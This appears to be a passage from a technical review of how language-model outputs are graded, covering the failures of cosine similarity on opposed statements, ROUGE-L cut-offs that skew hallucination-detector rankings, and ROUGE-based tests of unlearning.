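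A second test used triplets, each made up of a text by a participant, a statement that participant rated higher and one they rated lower. Cosine similarity gets a triplet right if the text is closer to the higher-rated statement, and guessing would get half of them right. Accuracy was between 58% and 65%, depending on the model, so cosine similarity provides some information about what people endorse, but not much.

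To find out where the information comes from, Blair and colleagues split each embedding into two parts. One part covers the few directions that carry stance and values. The other covers everything else, including style and wording. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine is simply a dot product, and it is the sum of a dot product for the stance part and one for the rest. Call the participant's text a, the statement that matches its stance p and the other statement n. Then:

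cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Δ_S is how much closer p is than n in stance, and Δ_T is how much closer p is in everything else. Cosine gives both the same weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stance adds 0.08 to the cosine for p, which agrees, and subtracts 0.08 from the cosine for n, which disagrees. Wording adds 0.74 for p and 0.92 for n, because n is a near copy. Δ_S is then 0.16 and Δ_T is −0.18, so n wrongly ranks above p, with a total of 0.84 against 0.82.

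In a similar example, sentence-T5-XL compared two sentences with the statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The cosine similarity was 0.87 for a near copy that says "illegal" and 0.82 for a sentence that supports secular legislation in different words.

According to Blair and colleagues, the two parts usually don't conflict in ordinary data because people who share a view often share wording. They did not measure this directly. To build triplets in which the two parts do conflict, they had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' texts twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the vocabulary, and once keeping the vocabulary but reversing the opinion. This produced 875 "hard triplets". Accuracy on these was 48.3% for sentence-T5-XL, 26.7% for e5-large, 8.2% for all-mpnet-base and 6.3% for BGE-large.

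The last three results are far worse than guessing. With BGE-large, an evaluator who always chose the text with the lower cosine would be right about 94% of the time. Blair and colleagues infer that the signal in ordinary data comes almost entirely from wording and other features that happen to correlate with people's preferences. The hard triplets support the slightly weaker conclusion that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict. Stance could still contribute something when they don't. The triplets are also extreme by design, since few people restate an opponent's view in the opponent's own words. Near copies with opposite conclusions are more likely in AI evaluation, where models often answer from the same template or repeat the wording of the question.

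Blair and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first was to retrain the models on artificial triplets of the same kind, built from 2,000 political and social issues separate from the test data. They also proved that such training favors reducing the weight on the wording part if wording favors the wrong statement on average, whatever the stance parts are. Let λ be that weight, with λ = 1 for ordinary cosine. The average loss is the expected value of log(1 + e^−(Δ_B + λΔ_T)), where Δ_B and Δ_T are the contributions of the stance and wording parts. Under the condition above, the loss rises as λ increases from 0. Because the loss curve bends upwards, it keeps rising to λ = 1, so any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower loss than cosine does. They stopped training early because continuing would have made the weight negative and penalised texts for sharing words.

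| Embedding model | Ordinary triplets, before | Ordinary triplets, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The gains on hard triplets are large, but GPT-4o wrote both the training and test triplets from the same instructions, so the models may partly have learned to handle that kind of rewriting. The gains on ordinary triplets, between 0.8 and 3.4 points, better indicate how much retraining helps with texts that people write. Two of the four models still scored well below chance on the hard triplets after retraining. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 errors that the best model still made, and it labeled 61% of them as surface similarity.

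The second repair leaves the embedding model unchanged and learns from votes on one topic. Blair and colleagues fitted a linear map that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, then measured the distance between texts in this smaller space. This method got 77.6% of ordinary triplets right and 81.1% of hard ones, although the fitting used no hard triplets. In the example about religion and politics, the near copy now scored −0.74 and the agreeing sentence 0.99. A more flexible, nonlinear map did worse on both kinds of triplet. The unmodified embedding must therefore already contain a good deal of information about stance in a simple form, but plain cosine obscures it by also comparing everything else in the embedding.

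The map needs some votes, but about 50 labeled triplets on a topic were enough for it to do better than the general retraining. Blair and colleagues mainly tested whether it ranks statements correctly for one person at a time, so their results don't justify a fixed cut-off, such as treating every pair above 0.8 as agreement.

### What a cosine of 0.99 means

A cosine also needs a point of comparison. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECOM, a set of recent questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. The researchers had four language models answer 11,515 of the questions and compared the answers with summaries of the replies people posted. Average cosines were between 0.991 and 0.995, while BLEU-1, which measures overlap in single words, was below 0.08. Krishnappa and colleagues call this a paradox and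 conclude that the models preserve meaning while using almost entirely different words.

That would follow if answers with a different meaning scored much lower, but one of the paper's examples suggests that they don't. The question was "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?", and the summary of the replies mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. A model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which is reasonable and on topic but was not in the summary. The cosine was 0.9952, which Krishnappa and colleagues present as near-perfect semantic alignment. In another example, a model asked for common words at work replied with a bare list beginning "Hello, thanks, please". The reference summary described the replies as a mix of jargon, colloquialisms and jokes, yet the cosine was 0.98.

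The missing comparison is the score of an unrelated answer. Krishnappa and colleagues could have paired each answer with the summary for some other question, but their main results include no such baseline. It matters because some models give almost any two texts a high cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of sentences for 19 models:

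| Embedding model | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 |
| E5-large | 0.696 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 |

Embeddings from general language models often vary mostly in a few directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, one of the 768 numbers in each embedding accounts for 41% of the variation. A number that is large for every text dominates the dot product and makes all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that removing just five of the numbers spread the embeddings out much more evenly in the models it tested, including RoBERTa.

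RECOM's cosines come from averaged embeddings of RoBERTa-large, which Parupudi did not test. How to interpret them depends on the baseline b, the average score of unrelated texts. Rescaling a score as (score − b)/(1 − b) gives 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for a perfect match. A cosine of 0.995 rescales to 0.89 if b is 0.954, as for RoBERTa-base, but to 0.50 if b is 0.990 and to 0 if b is 0.995.

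BERTScore does have a baseline. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over a million random pairs of sentences from the web and proposed this same rescaling to make the numbers easier to read. PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the official page for the software, gives an example in which an F1 of 0.959 from RoBERTa-large becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Krishnappa and colleagues report BERTScore F1 values between 0.833 and 0.848, also from RoBERTa-large. If they used the software's default settings, these rescale to between 0.01 and 0.10. By this measure, the answers were only slightly closer to their references than random sentences are to each other. The comparison is rough because RECOM's references are summaries and the baseline comes from single sentences, but it weighs against the conclusion that the answers preserve the meaning of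 the references.

Other results in the same paper fit poorly with that conclusion. An NLI model labeled 86% to 90% of the pairs as neutral and at most 9% as entailment. The low entailment rate suggests that most answers were not paraphrases of the summary. It doesn't mean the answers were bad, because a short answer can't be expected to cover everything in a summary of many replies.

Rescaling does not change the order of the scores, so RECOM's ranking of the four models stays the same. A low baseline does not solve the problem of opposites. With all-mpnet-base, unrelated sentences have an average cosine of about 0, so a cosine of 0.8 does show that two texts have something in common, but this is one of the models that got more than nine out of ten hard triplets wrong. An evaluator therefore needs to know the typical scores for both unrelated answers and opposed answers to the same question.

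Replacing cosine with a different formula helps mainly when a model's embeddings are very uneven. Parupudi tried 18 alternatives, such as comparing the rank order of the numbers in each embedding. The best alternative raised the correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055 for the nine models with the most uneven embeddings, but by only 0.001 for the other ten.

### Embeddings trained to detect opposition

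Several groups have trained embeddings to keep opposing texts apart. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil did so in 2024 for opinion mining. When Blair and colleagues tested the resulting model on their ordinary triplets, it got 58.5% right on average, less than the 65.2% of sentence-T5-XL, which has no such training. The stance-aware model beat sentence-T5-XL on a consultation about Seattle's minimum wage, with 68.1% against 60.7%, but got only 36.4% on a survey about personalised chatbots. One possible explanation is that a minimum wage has clear sides, while people's wishes for a chatbot may differ in many ways at once.

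SparseCL, published by Xu and colleagues in 2025, looks at how two embeddings differ as well as how far apart they are. The idea is that a paraphrase changes many of the numbers slightly, while a contradiction changes one fact and should therefore change a few numbers a lot. Xu and colleagues trained an extra embedding to behave this way and added a measure of how concentrated the difference is to the ordinary cosine. For a difference x with D numbers, the measure is:

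H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in x, and ‖x‖₂ is the length of the arrow. For a difference made up of four numbers, (2, 0, 0, 0) gives H = 1 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives H = 0.

Banerjee and Usbeck's system, MOLDCAST, appeared in December 2026. It describes each text with a set of slots. Each slot holds a commitment between 0 and 1, for whether the text says anything about that slot, and a value, for what it says. The clash between a query q and a stored passage d is:

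K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q × a_d × ‖v_q − v_d‖²

The sum runs over the n slots, with a for the commitments and v for the values. Suppose the only slot is the town's population in hundreds. The two sentences with 1,200 both have the value 12, so the clash between them is 0. Each has a clash of (12 − 14)² = 4 with the sentence with 1,400. If one text did not mention the population, its commitment would be close to 0 and so would the clash. The final score is the cosine plus a weighted clash, so that the cosine finds passages on the same subject and the clash picks out those that disagree. The transitivity argument does not apply to the clash, because two texts can both be far from a third and still be close to each other.

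A squared difference also expands into a sum of products, each with one factor that depends only on the query and one that depends only on the passage: (v_q − v_d)² = v_q² + v_d² − 2v_q v_d. Banerjee and Usbeck can therefore compute each passage's factors once, store them, and search a whole collection with standard software.

They first tested both systems on three existing benchmarks for finding contradictions. They scored the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

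| Benchmark | Cosine | SparseCL | MOLDCAST | SparseCL's gain kept without the query | MOLDCAST's gain kept without the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMARCO | 0.600 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 28% | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 0.597 | 0.966 | 0.957 | 63% | 95% |
| ArguAna | 0.657 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 79% | between 79% and 95% |

The last two columns show a control in which Banerjee and Usbeck replaced each query's learned representation with the average over all queries. Cosine could still compare the query with the passage, but the part of the system trained to detect contradictions no longer had information about the specific query. The system still kept much of its improvement over cosine. GPT-4 had written both the contradictions and the paraphrases in MSMARCO and HotpotQA, and the contradictions had a recognisable style, with more denials and negative claims. A single slot, used without any query, separated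 contradictions from paraphrases in HotpotQA with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system can therefore do well on these benchmarks largely by learning what a typical contradiction looks like.

Banerjee and Usbeck then built a benchmark on which that strategy can't work. They took pairs of sentences from real Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, such as a number, and paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back. Each paraphrase is a query whose correct result is the other sentence in the pair, not the one it paraphrases. A method that always prefers the same sentence can therefore get at most one of the two queries right.

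Plain cosine ranked the contradiction above the sentence that the query paraphrases for 1.2% of the 3,932 test queries. SparseCL did so for 12.1% and MOLDCAST for 39.9%. With the average query in place of the real one, MOLDCAST still reached 12.5%, so about 27 percentage points of its result come from comparing the two texts. All three methods fall below the 50% expected by chance because they include cosine in their scores, and cosine is almost always higher for the paraphrased sentence.

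Cosine's 1.2% is better than it sounds for an evaluator who wants to detect agreement. In the other 98.8% of cases, the sentence that agrees with the query had at least as high a cosine as the one that contradicts it, which is the right order. The hard triplets produced the opposite result because their paraphrases used different vocabulary, whereas translation into German and back keeps much of the original wording. In both tests, cosine tended to favor the text with the closer wording, whether or not it agreed.

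The Wikipedia benchmark also shows that cosine similarity ranks contradictions highly. Its NDCG@10 was 0.535. A correct passage in second place scores 0.63 and one outside the top ten scores zero, so at least 80% of the contradictions must have been in the top ten out of 41,888 sentences. A cut-off low enough to accept paraphrases with different wording would probably accept many of these contradictions too.

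MOLDCAST's improvement is mostly about numbers. Of the edits in the test queries, 61% changed a number, 21% changed a name and only 1% added or removed a negation, so the benchmark is weak evidence about pairs like R and A. Banerjee and Usbeck found that the learned values identify the numbers in a sentence but don't reflect their size, so a 6 clashes with a 7 as much as with a 90. This is a problem for an evaluator who accepts rounded figures, because "about 1,200" and "1,250" would clash as much as 1,200 and 9,000. SparseCL's measure of concentration failed on this benchmark, favoring the contradiction for only 44% of queries. Banerjee and Usbeck attribute this to the many words in which the query differs from both sentences, which mean that one changed fact hardly affects how concentrated the difference is.

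These systems compute an embedding for each text separately because they have to search large collections quickly. A model that processes both texts together can score a pair more accurately, but it can't use stored embeddings, and Xu and colleagues found it at least 200 times slower. Evaluators usually know which texts they want to compare, so the slower model is often practical for a few thousand pairs.

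## Grading answers against a reference

Evaluators often want to know how many of a model's answers are true, and whether an automatic detector can pick out the false ones. Both require marking each answer right or wrong. Many researchers have done this with a score that measures how similar the answer is to a reference. Mistakes in the marking affect every result that depends on it.

Research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, shows how large the effect can be. Hallucination detectors try to find them without a reference, for example from the probability the model assigned to its own words, or from how much its answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question. In several studies, changing the answer key changed which detectors looked best. One common key made answer length look like an excellent detector.

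### The 0.3 rule

A typical test of a detector has four steps:

1. Ask a model a question that has a reference answer, and record what it writes.
2. Compute ROUGE-L between the answer and the reference. If the score passes 0.3, label the answer correct. Otherwise, label it a hallucination.
3. Run the detector, which gives each answer a number that should be higher for hallucinations.
4. Compute the detector's AUROC, with the answers labeled as hallucinations as the positive cases.

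The AUROC measures how well the detector predicts the labels from step 2. Those labels must be correct for the AUROC to measure how well the detector finds false answers.

A cut-off of 0.3 looks lenient, but the references are very short. In the datasets that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, examined, most have only one or two words. Suppose an answer of n words contains all m words of the reference in the right order. Recall is then 1 and precision is m/n, so:

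ROUGE-L = 2m / (m + n)

This reaches 0.3 only if n is at most 5.67 times m. With a one-word reference, a correct answer fails if it is longer than five words. Three examples from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) show what the rule does in practice:

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | A 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends "published in 1813" | 0.15 | Hallucination |
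| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucination |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct |

All three labels are wrong. If R were the reference, the rule would also label A correct and B a hallucination.

Papers give different sources for the rule. *Position* (2026) traces it to *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. *The Illusion of Progress* credits a 2024 paper by the same three researchers and a colleague. The cut-off also varies. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) lists the grading methods of 67 papers, some of which use 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.3. At 0.7, an answer matches a one-word reference only if it is that same word.

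### Checking the key against people

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how the 0.3 rule affects the evaluation of detectors. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 questions from Google searches (NQ-Open), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, without the passages that contain the answers. The researchers labeled every answer twice, once with the 0.3 rule and once with a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer with the reference, taking the question into account.

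To find out which labels to trust, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to the Google questions. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But when ROUGE-L labeled an answer a hallucination, people agreed only 40.1% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the judge. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with "high precision", but its own table shows the opposite.) The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, but these reproduce all the figures it reports:

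| Label | Wrong according to people | Right according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L: hallucination | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L: correct | 3 | 30 |
| Judge: hallucination | 67 | 24 |
| Judge: correct | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE-L therefore rejected 100 of the 130 right answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so this is not its error rate on ordinary answers. Given the counts above, the 200 answers must include between 76 and 130 such disagreements. The sample also contained more good answers than usual. The judge accepted 55% of it, but only 36% to 39% of Mistral's answers to the full set of Google questions.

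Another comparison in the paper gives a better idea of the usual error rate, although it treats the judge's labels as the truth. With no examples in the prompt, the precision of ROUGE-L averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama across all three datasets, so about a third of the answers it rejected were right according to the judge.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, checked a random sample instead. They had four people grade each of 450 answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 had a kappa of about 0.2 with each of the four people. A language-model judge had a kappa between 0.80 and 0.85, almost as high as the people had with each other. The prompt asked for complete sentences, which puts ROUGE-L at a disadvantage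 when references are short. Still, the random sample supports the main finding of *The Illusion of Progress*, that the 0.3 rule is a poor substitute for human grading and a language-model judge is a much better one.

### Which model looks more truthful

The choice of key also changes how accurate the models appear. In the table below, from *The Illusion of Progress*, "examples" means that the prompt included five questions with short answers.

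| Questions | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| NQ-Open, examples | 28.1% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 58.8% | 71.1% | 29.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, examples | 63.7% | 69.4% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD, no examples | 20.2% | 25.0% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| SQuAD, examples | 22.0% | 18.3% | 16.0% | 22.6% |

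Five examples nearly tripled Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open when ROUGE-L was the measure, but slightly lowered it according to the judge. The examples probably led Mistral to write shorter answers, which the 0.3 rule favors. ROUGE-L also puts Llama ahead of Mistral in all six rows, while the judge puts Mistral ahead in four.

The judge's figures can mislead too, because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. Llama refused 139 of the NQ-Open questions without examples and 692 with them, which could account for its whole drop from 43.2% to 29.2%. A model that declines to answer hasn't said anything false, so an evaluator interested in truthfulness should count refusals separately.

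### Which detector looks best

The researchers then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. One of them is Perplexity, which for an answer of L tokens is:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, so Perplexity is high when the model gave its own words low probabilities. The table shows each detector's AUROC for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with no examples in the prompt. The researchers also tried answer length as a detector.

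| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Length of one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Spread of the model's internal representations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of those representations across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | Average improbability of the tokens | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
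| Length-normalised entropy | Uncertainty about wording across several answers | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | Another measure of spread, from one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length detected hallucinations better than any other method tested. With the judge's labels, it fell to fifth of seven, and semantic entropy rose from fifth to first. The 0.3 rule at first misled the researchers themselves. Their new detection method, adapted from eRank, looked promising until they tested it with the judge's labels.

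The paper's headline result is that Perplexity's score fell by up to 45.9%. That figure divides the drop of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual for a fall, gives about 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's apparent lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

This was the largest drop for any of the six detectors, but some scores rose. Without examples in the prompt, eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset scored higher with the judge's labels, seven of them with Llama. For example, semantic entropy's score for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832. Averaged over the three datasets, Llama's results for Perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed. The 0.3 rule therefore doesn't inflate every result. It inflated Mistral's scores most, probably because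 Mistral wrote longer answers.

### How length inflates the scores

Mistakes in an answer key do not automatically make detectors look better. Santilli and colleagues worked out what happens when the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to:

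measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.68, and one with a true AUROC of 0.60 will have a measured AUROC of 0.56. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher, so a large enough test will rank the two correctly.

Labeling mistakes that are unrelated to the scores a detector gives can only make it look worse, so they cannot explain Perplexity's result of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels. Its result of 0.584 with the judge's labels may be too low because of the judge's mistakes. But if those mistakes were unrelated to Perplexity and as common as in the 200 graded answers, the true figure would still be only about 0.62. The mistakes in the ROUGE-L labels must therefore have been related to the scores Perplexity gave.

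Answer length can create such a link. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right, and half of the answers in each group are short and half are long. Length then doesn't predict correctness, so its real AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose grading with the key marks every long answer wrong but makes no mistakes on short ones. It marks 25 short answers correct and the other 75 answers (50 long, 25 short) wrong. A randomly chosen answer marked wrong is longer than a randomly chosen answer marked correct two times out of three, and otherwise they tie. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is 0.83.

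Santilli and colleagues found this pattern across four datasets and four models. Longer answers were much less likely to pass the 0.3 rule, with a rank correlation of −0.6, while the judge's labels had almost no correlation with length. Several detectors also depend on length. The clearest example is a detector that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. Each extra token makes the product smaller, and its correlation with length had a magnitude of about 0.9. Simple length counts were competitive with real detectors when word overlap or embeddings were used to grade the answers, but came last when a language model graded them.

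In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues wrote that longer answers may be more uncertain when the goal is to match a short reference exactly, as in TriviaQA, and concluded that the benefit of correcting a detector for length is less clear there. Alternatively, a long answer may be less likely to match a short reference even when it is true, in which case a detector that penalises length is predicting grading errors.

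*The Illusion of Progress* tested the effect of length by repeating sentences within Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four. The formula for ROUGE-L predicts this rise. A four-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 0.40 and passes, but the same answer written twice scores 0.22 and fails, so repetition makes more of the labels depend on length. The paper doesn't name the detector used in this experiment. The starting scores for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of the Perplexity detector, but the starting score for SQuAD is 0.842, compared with Perplexity's 0.516.

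Answer length carries some information about correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers that the judge considered wrong tended to be longer. When the prompt included examples, the average length of several answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral against the judge's labels. Semantic entropy was only slightly better, at 0.77 and 0.73. Santilli and colleagues found instead that length came last, and the prompts may explain the difference. They asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for the shortest possible answer, and a model that writes a paragraph anyway may not know the answer.

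### Changing the cut-off or the score

A better cut-off solves part of the problem. At 0.1, a one-word reference allows answers of up to 19 words, enough for a short sentence. Ilia and Aziz found that ROUGE-L with this cut-off was among the best keys for Llama 8B's answers to TriviaQA, close to two language-model judges, while 0.3 gave only middling results. But the best cut-off depends on the questions. Santilli and colleagues report these ranges of kappa with their four graders, with 150 answers per dataset:

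| Key | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.1 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.38–0.48 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall of 1 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.65–0.79 |
| Language-model judge | 0.68–0.84 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.70–1.00 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1 helps a lot on TriviaQA but hurts a lot on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions, probably because the model gave many false answers there that shared a word or two with the reference. At 0.5, almost no full-sentence answer passes, so the key marks nearly everything wrong and matches human judgments no better than chance.

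ROUGE-L recall agrees better with people on all three datasets because it ignores extra words, so the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* passes. But "It was not published in 1813" would also pass. Santilli and colleagues point out that a list of several answers would pass too if it included the right one.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, switching to another similarity score did not help. The researchers measured how well each score separated answers the judge accepted from those it rejected, with no examples in the prompt. ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore and 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. ROUGE-L therefore ranks answers fairly well, and much of the trouble comes from using one fixed cut-off to turn its scores into labels.

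Because keys disagree, researchers can also make a detector look better, deliberately or not, by choosing a key that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this by choosing the key and cut-off that most favored each detector. Perplexity was among the three best detectors in 12.5% of cases when the key was the average of several judges, and in 44.4% with the most favorable key. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

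Poor keys can rank good detectors too low and bad ones too high. Ilia and Aziz had people grade answers by four models and then ranked seven detectors by those grades. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the best detector was asking the model how confident it was, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its average rank under the least accurate keys was 4.4. For Qwen 7B on the same dataset, the worst detector was predictive entropy, a measure of uncertainty that tends to grow with length, but its average rank under the least accurate keys was 1.3. The formula for unrelated mistakes explains part of this, because it predicts the largest drop in AUROC for the detectors furthest above 0.5. It can't explain why the worst detector ranked near the top, which requires mistakes that favor that detector. Ilia and Aziz also found that keys of similar accuracy could rank the detectors quite differently, so a key's accuracy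 is not enough to show whether it is suitable. These results rest on 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset, and only one person graded most of them.

### TruthfulQA and references for false answers

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, supplies both true and false reference answers. Its similarity metrics for written answers subtract an answer's similarity to the false references from its similarity to the true ones, and a positive difference counts in the answer's favor.

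Subtracting an answer's similarity to a false reference from its similarity to a true one works better than a fixed cut-off. Extra words lower both similarities, so a long answer can still have a positive difference. With R as the true reference and A as the false one, the ROUGE-L difference ranks B (0.10) above A (−0.05), which is correct. But a small change in wording can still reverse the result. "The model should not be delayed because the safety tests failed" supports the release, as A does, but it scores 0.91 against R and 0.86 against A, so the metric counts it as true.

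In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested a related method that grades TruthfulQA answers by their word overlap with the benchmark's multiple-choice options. They ran four detectors on two models with about 3 billion parameters. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA, close to guessing, but between 0.69 and 0.89 on TriviaQA. The overlap method also marked about 60% of the TruthfulQA answers correct, while Mittal and Mittal say the published accuracy of similar models is below 30%. They attribute the low AUROCs on TruthfulQA to the grading method rather than the detectors.

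The high accuracy figure is good evidence that something is wrong with the key, but the comparison with TriviaQA is weaker evidence than it seems. The TriviaQA key, which combined exact matching with token F1, accepted only 12 of one model's 200 answers and 5 of the other's, far below the 59% to 71% that Llama 8B reached in *The Illusion of Progress*. The smaller models may know less, but the key may also have rejected correct answers for being too long, which would make the detectors look better on TriviaQA than they are. The detectors could also actually be worse on TruthfulQA, because a model can repeat a popular misconception consistently and with high confidence. Human grades for a sample of answers from both datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

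### What researchers use now

Language-model judges have become the most common grading method in this field, but similarity scores are still widely used. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers published between 2020 and March 2026. Of these, 39% used a language-model judge, 28% used word overlap and 16% used semantic similarity, and some used more than one. Of the 61 papers that used an automatic method, only 14 checked it against human grades.

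Some recent papers try several cut-offs to show that their results don't depend on which one is chosen. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a way to measure uncertainty in models that answer questions about images, and reports that it beats the alternatives at every ROUGE-L cut-off tested. This is better than reporting one cut-off, especially since *Position* found that the ranking of methods can change with the cut-off. But all the cut-offs apply to the same score and penalise long answers, so a method that benefits from this could win at every one. Also grading the answers with a method that doesn't depend on length would be a stronger test.

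Standard software needs such checks too. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tried the rule-based matching in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used library for testing language models, and found it brittle for free-form answers. The researchers used a language-model judge instead and checked 100 of its grades by hand, disagreeing with fewer than 6%.

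For some tasks, an evaluator can avoid comparing texts. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend including problems with an exact test of correctness, such as programs that must pass a set of automated tests. They found that different detectors do well on different kinds of task, so results from programming problems cannot replace a test on factual questions.

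## Testing whether knowledge was removed or a request refused

Developers sometimes want to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted book. Retraining from scratch without that data usually costs too much, so they use unlearning, further training meant to leave the model as if it had never been trained on the data. To check the result, evaluators often ask about the removed facts and compare the replies with the original answers, treating low similarity as a sign of success. The error that made true answers look false in hallucination research can therefore make a failed removal look successful.

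### Reading forgetting from a low score

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *TOFU* by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning. One of its measures is ROUGE-L recall, which ignores extra words in a reply. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK* that researchers prefer recall to precision for this reason.

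MUSE, a benchmark by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has two ROUGE measures. The first gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. That is a test for copying, so word overlap is a suitable measure. The second is a test for knowledge. For n questions q with original answers a, and with f(q) for the model's reply, it is:

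knowledge memorization = (1/n) Σ ROUGE(f(q), a)

MUSE also applies this formula to questions the model should still be able to answer, where a high score is good. A correct answer in new words scores low, so it counts as successful forgetting on questions about material the model was meant to forget and as damage to the model on the others.

RWKU's questions cover 200 famous people whom models already know about from ordinary training, and it too relies on ROUGE. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows how relying on ROUGE can go wrong. Suppose the fact to be removed is in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris."

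| Reply | Gives the fact? | ROUGE-L recall, as reported | Ignoring capitals and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Marseille. | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | Yes | 0.17 | 0.50 |

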